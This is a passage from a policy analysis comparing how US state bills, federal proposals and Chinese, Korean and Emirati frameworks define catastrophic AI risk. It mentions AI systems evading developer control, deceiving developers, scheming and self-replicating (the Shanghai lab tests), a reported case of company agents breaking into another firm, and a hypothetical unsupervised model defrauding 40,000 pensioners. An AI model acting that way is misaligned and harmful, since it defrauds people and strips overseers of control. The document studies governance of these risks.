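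The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, reused the term "critical harm". It defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come about through a CBRN weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The definition dropped the catch-all and the separate entry for cyberattacks. The bill kept the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

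This version also limited a developer's responsibility for harm that other people inflicted using its model. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor", the person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A company whose model had helped a terrorist could have disputed each of these conditions.

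### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047. It replaced the earlier bill's term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", defined as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will contribute to harm of a certain size. AGORA's copy of the definition has several parts, and a risk must meet all of them.

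The first is the risk itself. The duty to assess it applies even if nobody has died, but the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". The risk can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the law also covers a model that has never left the company's servers. Storage matters because someone might steal the model.

The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count, as Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. If a rogue trading model caused a $50 billion fall in the stock market and did no other damage, none of that loss would count under this law.

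Under SB 53, the developer's conduct must "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. This makes the law easier to enforce, since a terrorist attack always has other causes, such as the attacker's own actions. SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's clause about people whose actions come between the developer's conduct and the harm.

All the harm must arise from "a single incident", a phrase that the definition does not explain. In that incident, a model must do one of three things:

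1. It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes obtaining money by fraud.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second entry covers less cyber offence than it seems to. Suppose a team of human hackers uses a model to write malicious code, checks the code, and then shuts down a power grid, causing $2 billion in damage. On the plain wording, the attack falls outside the definition, because people oversaw the model, it did not help with a CBRN weapon, and it did not escape anyone's control. SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the model had given precise instructions. Most AI-assisted attacks so far have had people in charge. Even in the largely automated intrusion of November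 2025, lawyers could dispute whether the remaining human involvement was meaningful oversight.

The third entry added loss of control to the listed behaviours for the first time in these bills, but an escape counts only if it could foreseeably lead to harm above the thresholds.

The definition has three exclusions. The first is for lawful activity of the federal government, which would presumably include a lawful military strike that used a frontier model. The second is for harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third is for information that is already public "in a substantially similar form". SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but only for information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get. SB 53 omits that condition, so a method published in an old technical journal may count as public even if hardly anyone could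 find it. But SB 53 is stricter on another point, because information does not count as public if its only other source is another foundation model.

The definition does not mention manipulation. It covers deception that takes people's money, because that is theft, and a separate part of the law covers a model that deceives its own developer. But if AI models posing as a million neighbours persuaded people not to vote, the definition would not apply, because there would be no deaths, lost property or listed behaviour. Adding manipulation to the three listed behaviours would not solve this unless the legislature also found a way to measure the harm.

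The statute's opening findings refer to the California report that Newsom had commissioned and list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as possible dangers. The report includes all three among the dangers with growing but unclear evidence, so it probably influenced the choice of examples, although the statute's definition is much narrower.

### Forty thousand frauds

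Whether a very large harm counts can depend on the words "single incident". A criminal gang could, for example, give a frontier model a list of pensioners and tell it to phone them, pretend to be their bank and talk them into moving their savings, with nobody in the gang supervising the calls. If the model defrauded 40,000 people of $30,000 each over three months, the losses would total $1.2 billion.

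This case meets most of the definition. The loss is above $1 billion, obtaining money by fraud is theft, and the model acted without meaningful oversight. Whether it meets the rest depends on whether the fraud counts as one incident or 40,000.

A prosecutor could argue that this was a single incident because the gang gave one instruction to one model and used the same method throughout. A single poisoned batch of medicine can likewise hurt people in many towns. The developer's lawyers would reply that each victim had a different conversation on a different day and lost money in a separate crime. On that view, the largest incident cost $30,000, about 1/33,000 of the threshold.

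The wording probably favors the developer. SB 1047 covered a "series of cyberattacks", and New York's first text had no single-incident rule, so other drafters knew how to include harm that builds up. The word "single" must have a purpose. Still, a court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, and there is no obvious way to predict whether it would. Insurers have long fought over similar language. After the September 2001 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers spent years in court over whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two.

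Suppose the same model, again unsupervised, breaks into a payments company one night and steals $1.2 billion. This cyberattack and theft is clearly one incident. The loss is the same, but it may harm people less, because the company might be insured and the pensioners probably aren't.

The difference affects what a developer does before either crime happens. Its safety framework has to address a foreseeable risk of the break-in, but can ignore mass fraud if the developer's lawyers think that frauds count one at a time. Whether mass fraud meets the definition also depends on how the criminals organise themselves. If three unconnected gangs each stole $400 million with the same model, none would reach $1 billion, even if a court treated each gang's campaign as one incident. The definition also uses the singular "a frontier model", which fits poorly with harm that many agents cause together.

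### New York and Illinois adopt the text

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the amendments replaced much of the text but kept several provisions. The amending bill, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the article that the legislature had passed and replaces it with one that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

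The changes weakened New York's law in some ways and broadened it in others. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and required the loss to come from a single incident. But they also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 51, added evading control to the listed behaviours, and removed the clause that could have shielded developers from responsibility for other people's acts. Because that clause is gone, Gluck regards the new standard of causation as broad.

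New York's findings also repeat California's sentence about the concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", but leave out its references to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's, including its exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts the act as the third state law built on "the same core regulatory template". A company can therefore use much of the same paperwork in all three states.

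Illinois added an audit requirement. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings along with a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, which cover catastrophic risks. A company could therefore pass its audit without the public learning anything about the risk of mass fraud or manipulation.

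The three states also share a narrow definition of the incidents that companies must report. Theft of a model counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control. Companies must also report cases where a catastrophic risk has led to harm, or where a model has deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and New York's first text would have required a report on any stolen model that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. California allows 15 days for most reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but the shorter deadline doesn't help when a theft isn't reportable.

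### The federal versions

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House. He had also negotiated a broader discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

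The FRONTIER Act keeps California's thresholds, single-incident requirement, three behaviours and exclusions. One of its two changes to the weapons clause adds "cyber weapon" to the four kinds of CBRN weapon. The bill doesn't define the term, but it could cover code that human hackers used a model to write for an attack on the grid.

Second, the federal wording replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". The test becomes whether people could have got the help anyway, rather than how good it was. A model that told a struggling beginner why his culture kept dying might not be giving expert-level help, but the federal wording might still cover it if that help wasn't available elsewhere.

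Under the new phrase, a developer could also argue that assistance is publicly available if a rival has already released a model that anyone can download and that gives the same advice. This is close to Meta's argument that only "net new" help should count. The bill's exclusion for public information still does not count other foundation models as a source, but the weapons clause has no such limit. If courts accepted the argument, each dangerous release would make the next one easier to justify.

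The federal bill also relies more heavily on the definition. It would require the very largest developers to have a licensed independent organisation assess whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Risk is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Benefits of any kind count, including cheaper software and faster medical research, but they are weighed only against the harms in the definition. A model that saved companies billions could therefore do very well in the assessment even if it badly damaged public debate.

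The FRONTIER Act covers more incidents than the state laws. It drops the requirement that a stolen model or a loss of control cause death or bodily injury. If a company's agents broke into another firm, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and nobody was injured, the developer might have to report the break-in as a loss of control under the Act. In California, the developer would have to report it only if it fit one of the other categories.

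Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, but adds a second list of four "enumerated" risks that companies would have to test for: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Anthropic expected that governments might need to adjust this list over time.

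By October, Anthropic was circulating a bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries Reuters' account of Politico's report on the draft. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This account does not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or automated research.

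These are conditions for blocking a model, so the draft's testing duties may cover more. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflects its June framework. But as reported, the government could not use this power to block a model that was about to help someone make nerve gas, even though Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for chemical weapons.

The table compares the texts. "State laws" means SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, which have practically identical definitions. The last column covers only what the press reported.

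| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE as passed (2025) | State laws (2025–2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Anthropic draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | $500 million or more (not for CBRN) | $1 billion or more | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
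| Single incident required | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Weapons | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN and cyber | Biological |
| Kind of help with weapons | "Materially enabled" | "Materially enabled" | "Expert-level assistance" | Assistance "not publicly available" | Not reported |
| Cyberattacks | By a model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by a model | By a model without oversight | By a model without oversight, or help with a cyber weapon | Listed |
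| Other crimes | Most serious crimes | Most serious crimes | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Not reported |
| Evading control | No separate entry | No separate entry | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not reported |
| Catch-all | Yes | No | No | No | Not reported |
| The 40,000 frauds | Probably covered | Probably covered | Only if one incident | Only if one incident | Probably not covered |

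### Is the definition too narrow?

One complaint about the definition is that its thresholds are too high, and another is that its list of risks is too short. Gluck describes the casualty and damage thresholds as high, and expert-level assistance as "a relatively high standard".

Whether the thresholds are too high depends on what the definition is for. The figures of 51 people and $1 billion are low compared with the harms that Shevlane and colleagues called extreme in 2023. For planning, the thresholds probably make little difference, because a serious biological attack would easily exceed them. They matter more for incident reporting, because a company may not have to report a stolen model until somebody is hurt, and the warning might then come too late.

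The second complaint is harder to answer. The AI company employees whose statement opened the SB 1047 analysis were worried about inequality and manipulation as well as loss of control, but only loss of control is covered by the laws that passed. California's list is also hard to update. Every year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but that review doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". In New York and Illinois, agencies can use their annual reports to recommend changes to any part of the law. Even for the listed risks, Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires a company to run any particular test.

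Defenders of the definition value a clear, limited duty. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic argued that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did, and that it "appropriately focuses on large companies". California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms behind the frontier, but accepted that they might need rules later. In its June framework, Anthropic justified its own short list by arguing that these harms are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

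A closed list also makes legal sense. If the government can fine a company or block its product, the company should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden, and a court would struggle to decide when public debate had become catastrophically worse.

That argument is strongest for laws that forbid things, but the state laws mostly require companies to write plans, follow them and publish summaries. A longer list would require some extra testing and writing from a large developer. SB 1047 demanded a lot of developers by combining a ban on releasing dangerous models with a vague catch-all. The laws that followed dropped both, although the catch-all would have been much less burdensome without the ban.

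### What Congress has in front of it

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by the November 2026 midterm elections. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, have been working with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, on a third proposal that competes with the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Semafor reported that only this proposal had a chance of passing before 2027, and that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on its unpublished text.

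Cruz wrote that the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke more generally of guardrails for the risks of AI systems. If Cruz's phrase describes the whole bill, the bill would leave out both cyberattacks and loss of control. It would also differ from Anthropic's reported list, which omits nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are the only danger that all three federal proposals clearly share, so a federal law could cover far fewer risks than the states have agreed on.

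In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl that the senators had been close to proposing their bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The headline did not specify the disagreements, but one possible subject is whether a federal law should override state laws. In June Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed rules at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and even then to displace only the functions that the federal rules took over. Its October draft would reportedly override certain state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" in CNA's report, but also "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

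The draft would also stop any other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. No such limits applied in June, when the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January, though its framework and audit duties begin a year later. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, Morrison Foerster expects enforcement in New York to start in January 2027 too.

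## 2025–2026: similar lists in China and elsewhere, and what explains the agreement

While American legislators copied one definition from bill to bill, laboratories, companies and standards bodies in Asia and the Gulf drew up their own lists. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, argued that the major powers now share four concerns, which are close to those on the short list. This is fairly accurate for the laboratories and companies that test models in those countries, but much less so for their governments, whose official texts tend to list far more dangers or none.

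### A laboratory in Shanghai

The Chinese text closest to Western company frameworks comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, and the laboratory applied it that month to 18 models from China, the United States and Europe. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas:

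- cyber offence;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- uncontrolled AI research and development;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI agents.

The first three items are headings from the short list, without nuclear and radiological weapons. Deception, uncontrolled research and self-replication are all ways people might lose control of a model, which the short list covers under one heading. Only collusion has no equivalent on the short list.

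The method would also be familiar to anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI. For each risk, the laboratory considers where someone would deploy the model, who or what would pose the threat, and which ability would make the harm possible. It then draws a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" at what it considers intolerable. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a developer whose model passes the red line should suspend development or deployment. None of the 18 models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and none did for cyber offence. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of them had crossed it. (The cyber result describes models available by July 2025 and is now out of date.)

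Despite its familiar heading, the Shanghai test for "uncontrolled" research checks whether a model secretly pursues a different objective while appearing to follow its developers' objective. It doesn't cover the faster AI progress that concerns Anthropic.

### Nearly thirty risks in China's official framework

The Chinese government's guidance has a much longer list. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024 and Framework 2.0 a year later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0.

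Framework 2.0 covers both weapons and loss of control. It warns that models learn the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from their training data, and that terrorists could use the models to acquire this knowledge. It recommends leaving such material out of the training data. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage about future systems that might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. The framework's remedies include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

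Framework 2.0's largest additions are in a new class of "derivative" risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* summarises these as lost jobs, pressure on energy and resources, and ethical concerns such as amplified bias and threats to education. The framework also covers emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. China's official list grew while the EU Code and the International AI Safety Report both dropped entries, including those on discrimination and bias.

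The framework isn't binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into technical standards faster than the United States would. They also point out that China's binding AI rules have so far mainly served to control politically sensitive content. China and the EU might therefore agree that manipulation is a risk but mean different things by it. The EU Code is about someone who deceives or pressures the public, whereas a Chinese censor may object to a model that tells people something true.

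Translation may also make the agreement look stronger than it is. The framework's official English version translates the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety", but the word can mean "security" too. It can refer to a runaway AI system, a software flaw or a forbidden political topic.

### South Korea names no dangers, and an Emirati company names a few

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for handling safety incidents. It doesn't specify which risks they must look for. Many of the Act's other duties concern "high-impact" uses such as healthcare, hiring and lending, where a bad decision can leave someone without treatment, a job or a loan.

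A Korean developer could therefore satisfy the duty with the short list or a different one. METR counts Naver, the country's largest internet company, among the twelve companies with frontier safety policies. Naver's policy divides the risks into misuse and loss of control.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, also has one of the twelve policies, a framework it promised at Seoul and published in February 2025. Its first thresholds are for biological threats and offensive cyber capabilities. G42 also mentions autonomy and manipulation in the framework, but does not set thresholds of the same kind for them.

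| Text | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab's tests (2025) | Biological and chemical | Named | Named, as three separate risks | Named | Collusion |
| TC260, Framework 2.0 | Nuclear, biological and chemical, plus missiles | Named | Named | Mostly as control of content | Jobs, energy, bias, education, emotional dependence |
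| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named, but AI-made content needs labels | High-impact uses such as hiring and lending |
| G42's framework | Biological | Named | Mentioned | Mentioned | Nothing substantial |

### Do the major powers share four risks?

The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) makes the strongest claim of agreement. It argues for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would leave each country's regulation in place and add common safeguards against the four worst dangers: offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), countries moving in a similar direction include the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

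The Shanghai laboratory's tests fit this very well. But neither the laboratory nor G42, a company, can speak for a country, even though both are close to their governments. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article supporting the report, blurs this distinction when it says that "China and the UAE have published frontier risk frameworks". It also counts South Korea's law as evidence, although that law names none of the four. The article says Brazil has passed a law, but the report's own summary says Brazil is still developing one.

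Searching for shared risks across long documents is also unreliable, because the search will find whatever the searcher had in mind. TC260's list is so long that it overlaps with almost any other. One could use the same method to claim a global consensus on bias, which appears in Framework 2.0, the G7 code and Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, and underlies much of South Korea's concern with hiring and lending.

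The lists also use similar headings for different risks. The Group's cyber category, as ICT4Peace summarises it, includes the use of AI in early warning and command systems for nuclear weapons, where shorter decision times could lead to a catastrophic mistake. Such a mistake could happen without anyone attacking a computer, so a test of a model's hacking skills would not detect the risk.

The report is more careful than some of its publicity. Its proposed compact would commit countries to preventing only two of the four risks, the "ultimate dangers" of weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the report also concludes that AI safety governance is becoming more multipolar rather than converging on one model. The GCSP article, by contrast, has the heading "The four risks nobody disputes", but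 then describes the fourth as the most debated.

Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026) says that the Group and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, have jointly steered a process since January 2025 to develop convergence between countries on this subject. After eighteen months of encouraging countries to agree, the Group is well placed to know what they think, but it is also likely to be generous in judging their progress.

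### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

The international summits moved away from the short list of catastrophic risks. The February 2025 summit in Paris "highlighted innovation, real-world applications, and economic prospects", in the words of the Policy Center for the New South (2025), while also addressing wider risks. Its main statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, has priorities that include access for poorer countries, open and trustworthy systems, avoiding market concentration, good jobs and lower energy use. It does not list biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control as dangers to assess. China and India signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that it did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or deal properly with national security.

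"Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The others included skills, social inclusion, science, economic development and wider access to computing power and data. The UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, has a similarly broad mandate. It is meant to assess AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, but only in non-military matters, so it is poorly suited to discussing weapons.

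This does not mean that India or Brazil disputes the danger of an engineered pathogen, since both signed the Bletchley Declaration. A summit statement records what governments want to emphasise together, and a government can care about both access and bioweapons. But countries' priorities do differ. One reason, according to a passage of the Group's own report quoted by Founding Fuel, is that perceptions of risk vary with a country's "level of AI development". If few people in a country can afford a frontier model, its ministers will probably worry more about being left out than about losing control of one.

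Chinese officials talk about both the risks of AI and its benefits. In its statement on Framework 2.0, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator presents the framework partly as a way to spread the benefits of AI around the world. About a week later, China used the UN General Assembly to promote an initiative on AI adoption rather than its list of risks.

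Agreeing on a list may also be attractive because it requires few concessions. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety*, a report from July 2026, finds that shared risk taxonomies are among the most feasible subjects for cooperation, since nobody has to reveal sensitive details or share computing power. The report is much less optimistic about rapid convergence in Latin America, which has no regional framework and where countries depend on foreign technology firms.

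### Copied words and copied numbers

If lists agree because drafters copy each other, they should share phrases and figures as well as ideas. The American state laws clearly do. Outside the United States, the best example is TC260's first framework. Its warning about weapons refers to non-experts, as President Biden's 2023 executive order does, and uses the same four verbs in the same sequence ("design, synthesize, acquire, or use"). Its description of cyberattacks is also nearly the same. It is very unlikely that the drafters arrived at this wording independently.

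The Chinese text copies only part of the list, however, leaving out radiological weapons and adding missiles. A year later, Framework 2.0 gave its own account of how dangerous knowledge gets into a model, with more on training data and terrorists.

The GCSP article puts the threshold in South Korea's implementing decree at roughly 10^26 operations, combined with criteria for capability and social impact. Biden's order used the same figure, while the EU uses 10^25. South Korea therefore seems to have borrowed a way to identify powerful models, but not a list of the risks they pose. The article also places a tier of the TC260 framework near 10^26, but Sheehan and Singer describe a grading system based on a system's intelligence, application and scale of use, with no figure for computing power.

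### Evidence and measurement

Scientific evidence could also produce agreement, since biology is the same in every country. In that case, lists should change when findings do, and sometimes they have. Jiang reports that TC260 attributed its revision to progress "beyond expectation", particularly reasoning models and small, capable open models. Framework 2.0 has much more on the risks of open models than the first edition did.

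Other changes don't follow the evidence. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion three months before the Shanghai laboratory found that most models had crossed its warning line for persuasion. Cyber offence was already on nearly every list in 2023, when the British government described the help that models gave attackers as limited. In February, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It covers five areas, which don't include biological and chemical risks (AI45Lab, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*), although the previous version had said that these needed deeper study. The laboratory may have lacked time or suitable experts, but a list that followed the evidence would probably have kept them.

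Ease of measurement explains more. If it shapes the lists, organisations that test models should have short lists of things they can test, and bodies that only write guidance should have longer ones. The table roughly matches this. Tests are also easy to reuse in other countries. The Shanghai laboratory ran some of its experiments with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI institute.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, shows how a definition can limit what gets measured. Anthropic's first policy limited its definition to devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without the model. Kasirzadeh objects that this misses indirect causes, such as an international AI arms race that makes a war more likely. Evaluators can test whether a model explains how to grow a virus, but they have no comparable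 test for whether releasing the model has made two governments more suspicious of each other.

But ease of measurement can't fully explain which risks stay on the lists, because bias is among the easiest things to test in a language model and it keeps disappearing.

### Weapons law and national security

National security is the most likely explanation. Governments already have treaties, export controls and agencies for weapons, so a danger that fits them already has officials responsible for it. If that is the reason for the agreement, the lists should use the vocabulary of arms control and focus particularly on terrorists. TC260's Framework 2.0 lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, adds missiles, and warns that AI could undermine "existing control regimes". The missiles are a small but telling detail, because international rules against proliferation, such as the UN Security Council's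 Resolution 1540 of 2004, cover the same three kinds of weapons together with the means of delivering them. Those rules aim to keep both from non-state actors.

Rival powers can also agree on the danger from terrorists without giving anything up. In May 2026, according to the GCSP article, the US Treasury Secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Three months earlier in Munich, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had discussed the misuse of AI by such groups with the Brookings Institution. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effect on international security"), a collection of papers by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (鲁, 肖, 2026), came out of that discussion. Agreeing on cyber offence is harder because both governments have hackers of their own. This may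 be part of why the ministers at Seoul left cyberattacks out of their statement.

The clearest test comes from two public institutes that changed direction in 2025. In February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave priority to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Both governments kept the subjects that fitted a security agency and dropped bias, without claiming that it had become less common or harder to measure.

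These changes show how the list narrowed, but they came too late to explain how it began. Biden's order had, however, already used a national defence statute for its reporting duty in 2023. The changes also don't explain why the list includes loss of control, because no weapons treaty covers a machine that resists its operators, and the American announcement did not mention that risk. China may have its own reason for including it. Sheehan and Singer suggest that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control.

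Some Chinese scholars think the comparison with weapons has gone too far. Su and Jia (苏 and 贾, 2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its properties and its effects on security, and that treating AI as a Cold War contest between two superpowers ignores everyone else. If they are right, security concerns may explain the list without justifying it.

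### Companies and experts

In their 1983 article *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three kinds of pressure make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Under mimetic pressure, organisations that are unsure what to do copy ones that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next.

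G42 could illustrate all three explanations. It relies on American chips and has Microsoft as an investor, so it has good reason to adopt rules that the US government would recognise. The Seoul commitments let it choose which risks to cover, and it began with two that were already on OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists.

The evidence for expert networks is unusually direct, because the same people contributed to several of these efforts. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from G42, the Korea AI Safety Institute and CAICT, a research academy under the Chinese government, along with Stephen Clare of the International AI Safety Report. Scott Singer, who analysed Framework 2.0 with Matt Sheehan, was also a lead writer of the California report. Some experts also have access to top political leaders. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that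 Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at a Shanghai conference that July about losing control of AI that improves itself. Expert networks are probably the best available explanation for why loss of control spread to so many lists when there was little evidence of it outside laboratories and no existing law to attach it to.

Company influence is easy to see in the Shanghai laboratory's report, which cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Google when it introduces the idea of frontier risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that emerging laws in the United States and Europe increasingly build the companies' own frameworks into reporting requirements. The record is less clear in China. TC260 credits Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to Framework 2.0, but its list still grew to include lost jobs and energy use. Perhaps the companies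 had little influence or saw no need to resist a document that doesn't bind them.

These lists agree most on biological weapons, but that entry is the least useful for explaining why the lists agree, because every explanation predicts it. American and Chinese drafters used the same words for these weapons, scientists have some evidence of the danger, evaluators have tests for it, a treaty has banned the weapons since 1975, and the leading companies put them near the top of their own policies. Records of who proposed each entry would help to separate the explanations, as the EU chairs' published criteria did for the Code. TC260 has named the organisations that contributed to its framework, but we can't tell from those names who proposed including missiles.

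## Measuring what the short list covers and omits

To find out how much the short list leaves out, researchers have compared AI rules with a much longer catalogue of risks, graded AI companies' policies, and asked experts which risks worry them most. The results support most of what is on the list, but some of the risks it omits have hardly any AI rules of their own.

### Twenty-four kinds of risk

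Most of these comparisons use the MIT AI Risk Repository as their catalogue. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered existing lists of AI risks. Their search found 17,288 records, and they screened 7,945 before software rated the rest as unlikely to be relevant. Screening, citations and expert suggestions produced 43 documents, and later recommendations brought the total to 74. These documents contain 1,725 risks. The team revised an existing classification to fit them and sorted 1,506 into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Most of the others were too vague or didn't count as risks.

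The Repository records what people have written about, not how much harm each risk does. Only 7% of the source documents mention risks from several AI agents interacting.

The table lists all 24 subdomains, with slightly shortened names. The last two columns come from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which counted how many of 684 US federal documents mention each risk and how many describe clear measures against it.

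| Domain | Subdomain | On the short list? | Documents that mention it | In detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination | No | 87 | 37 |
| | Toxic content | No | 38 | 17 |
| | Unequal performance across groups | No | 84 | 32 |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | No | 184 | 48 |
| | Security flaws in AI systems | No | 332 | 73 |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | No | 91 | 25 |
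| | Loss of a shared view of reality | No | 41 | 12 |
| Malicious use | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Partly | 130 | 50 |
| | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Yes | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
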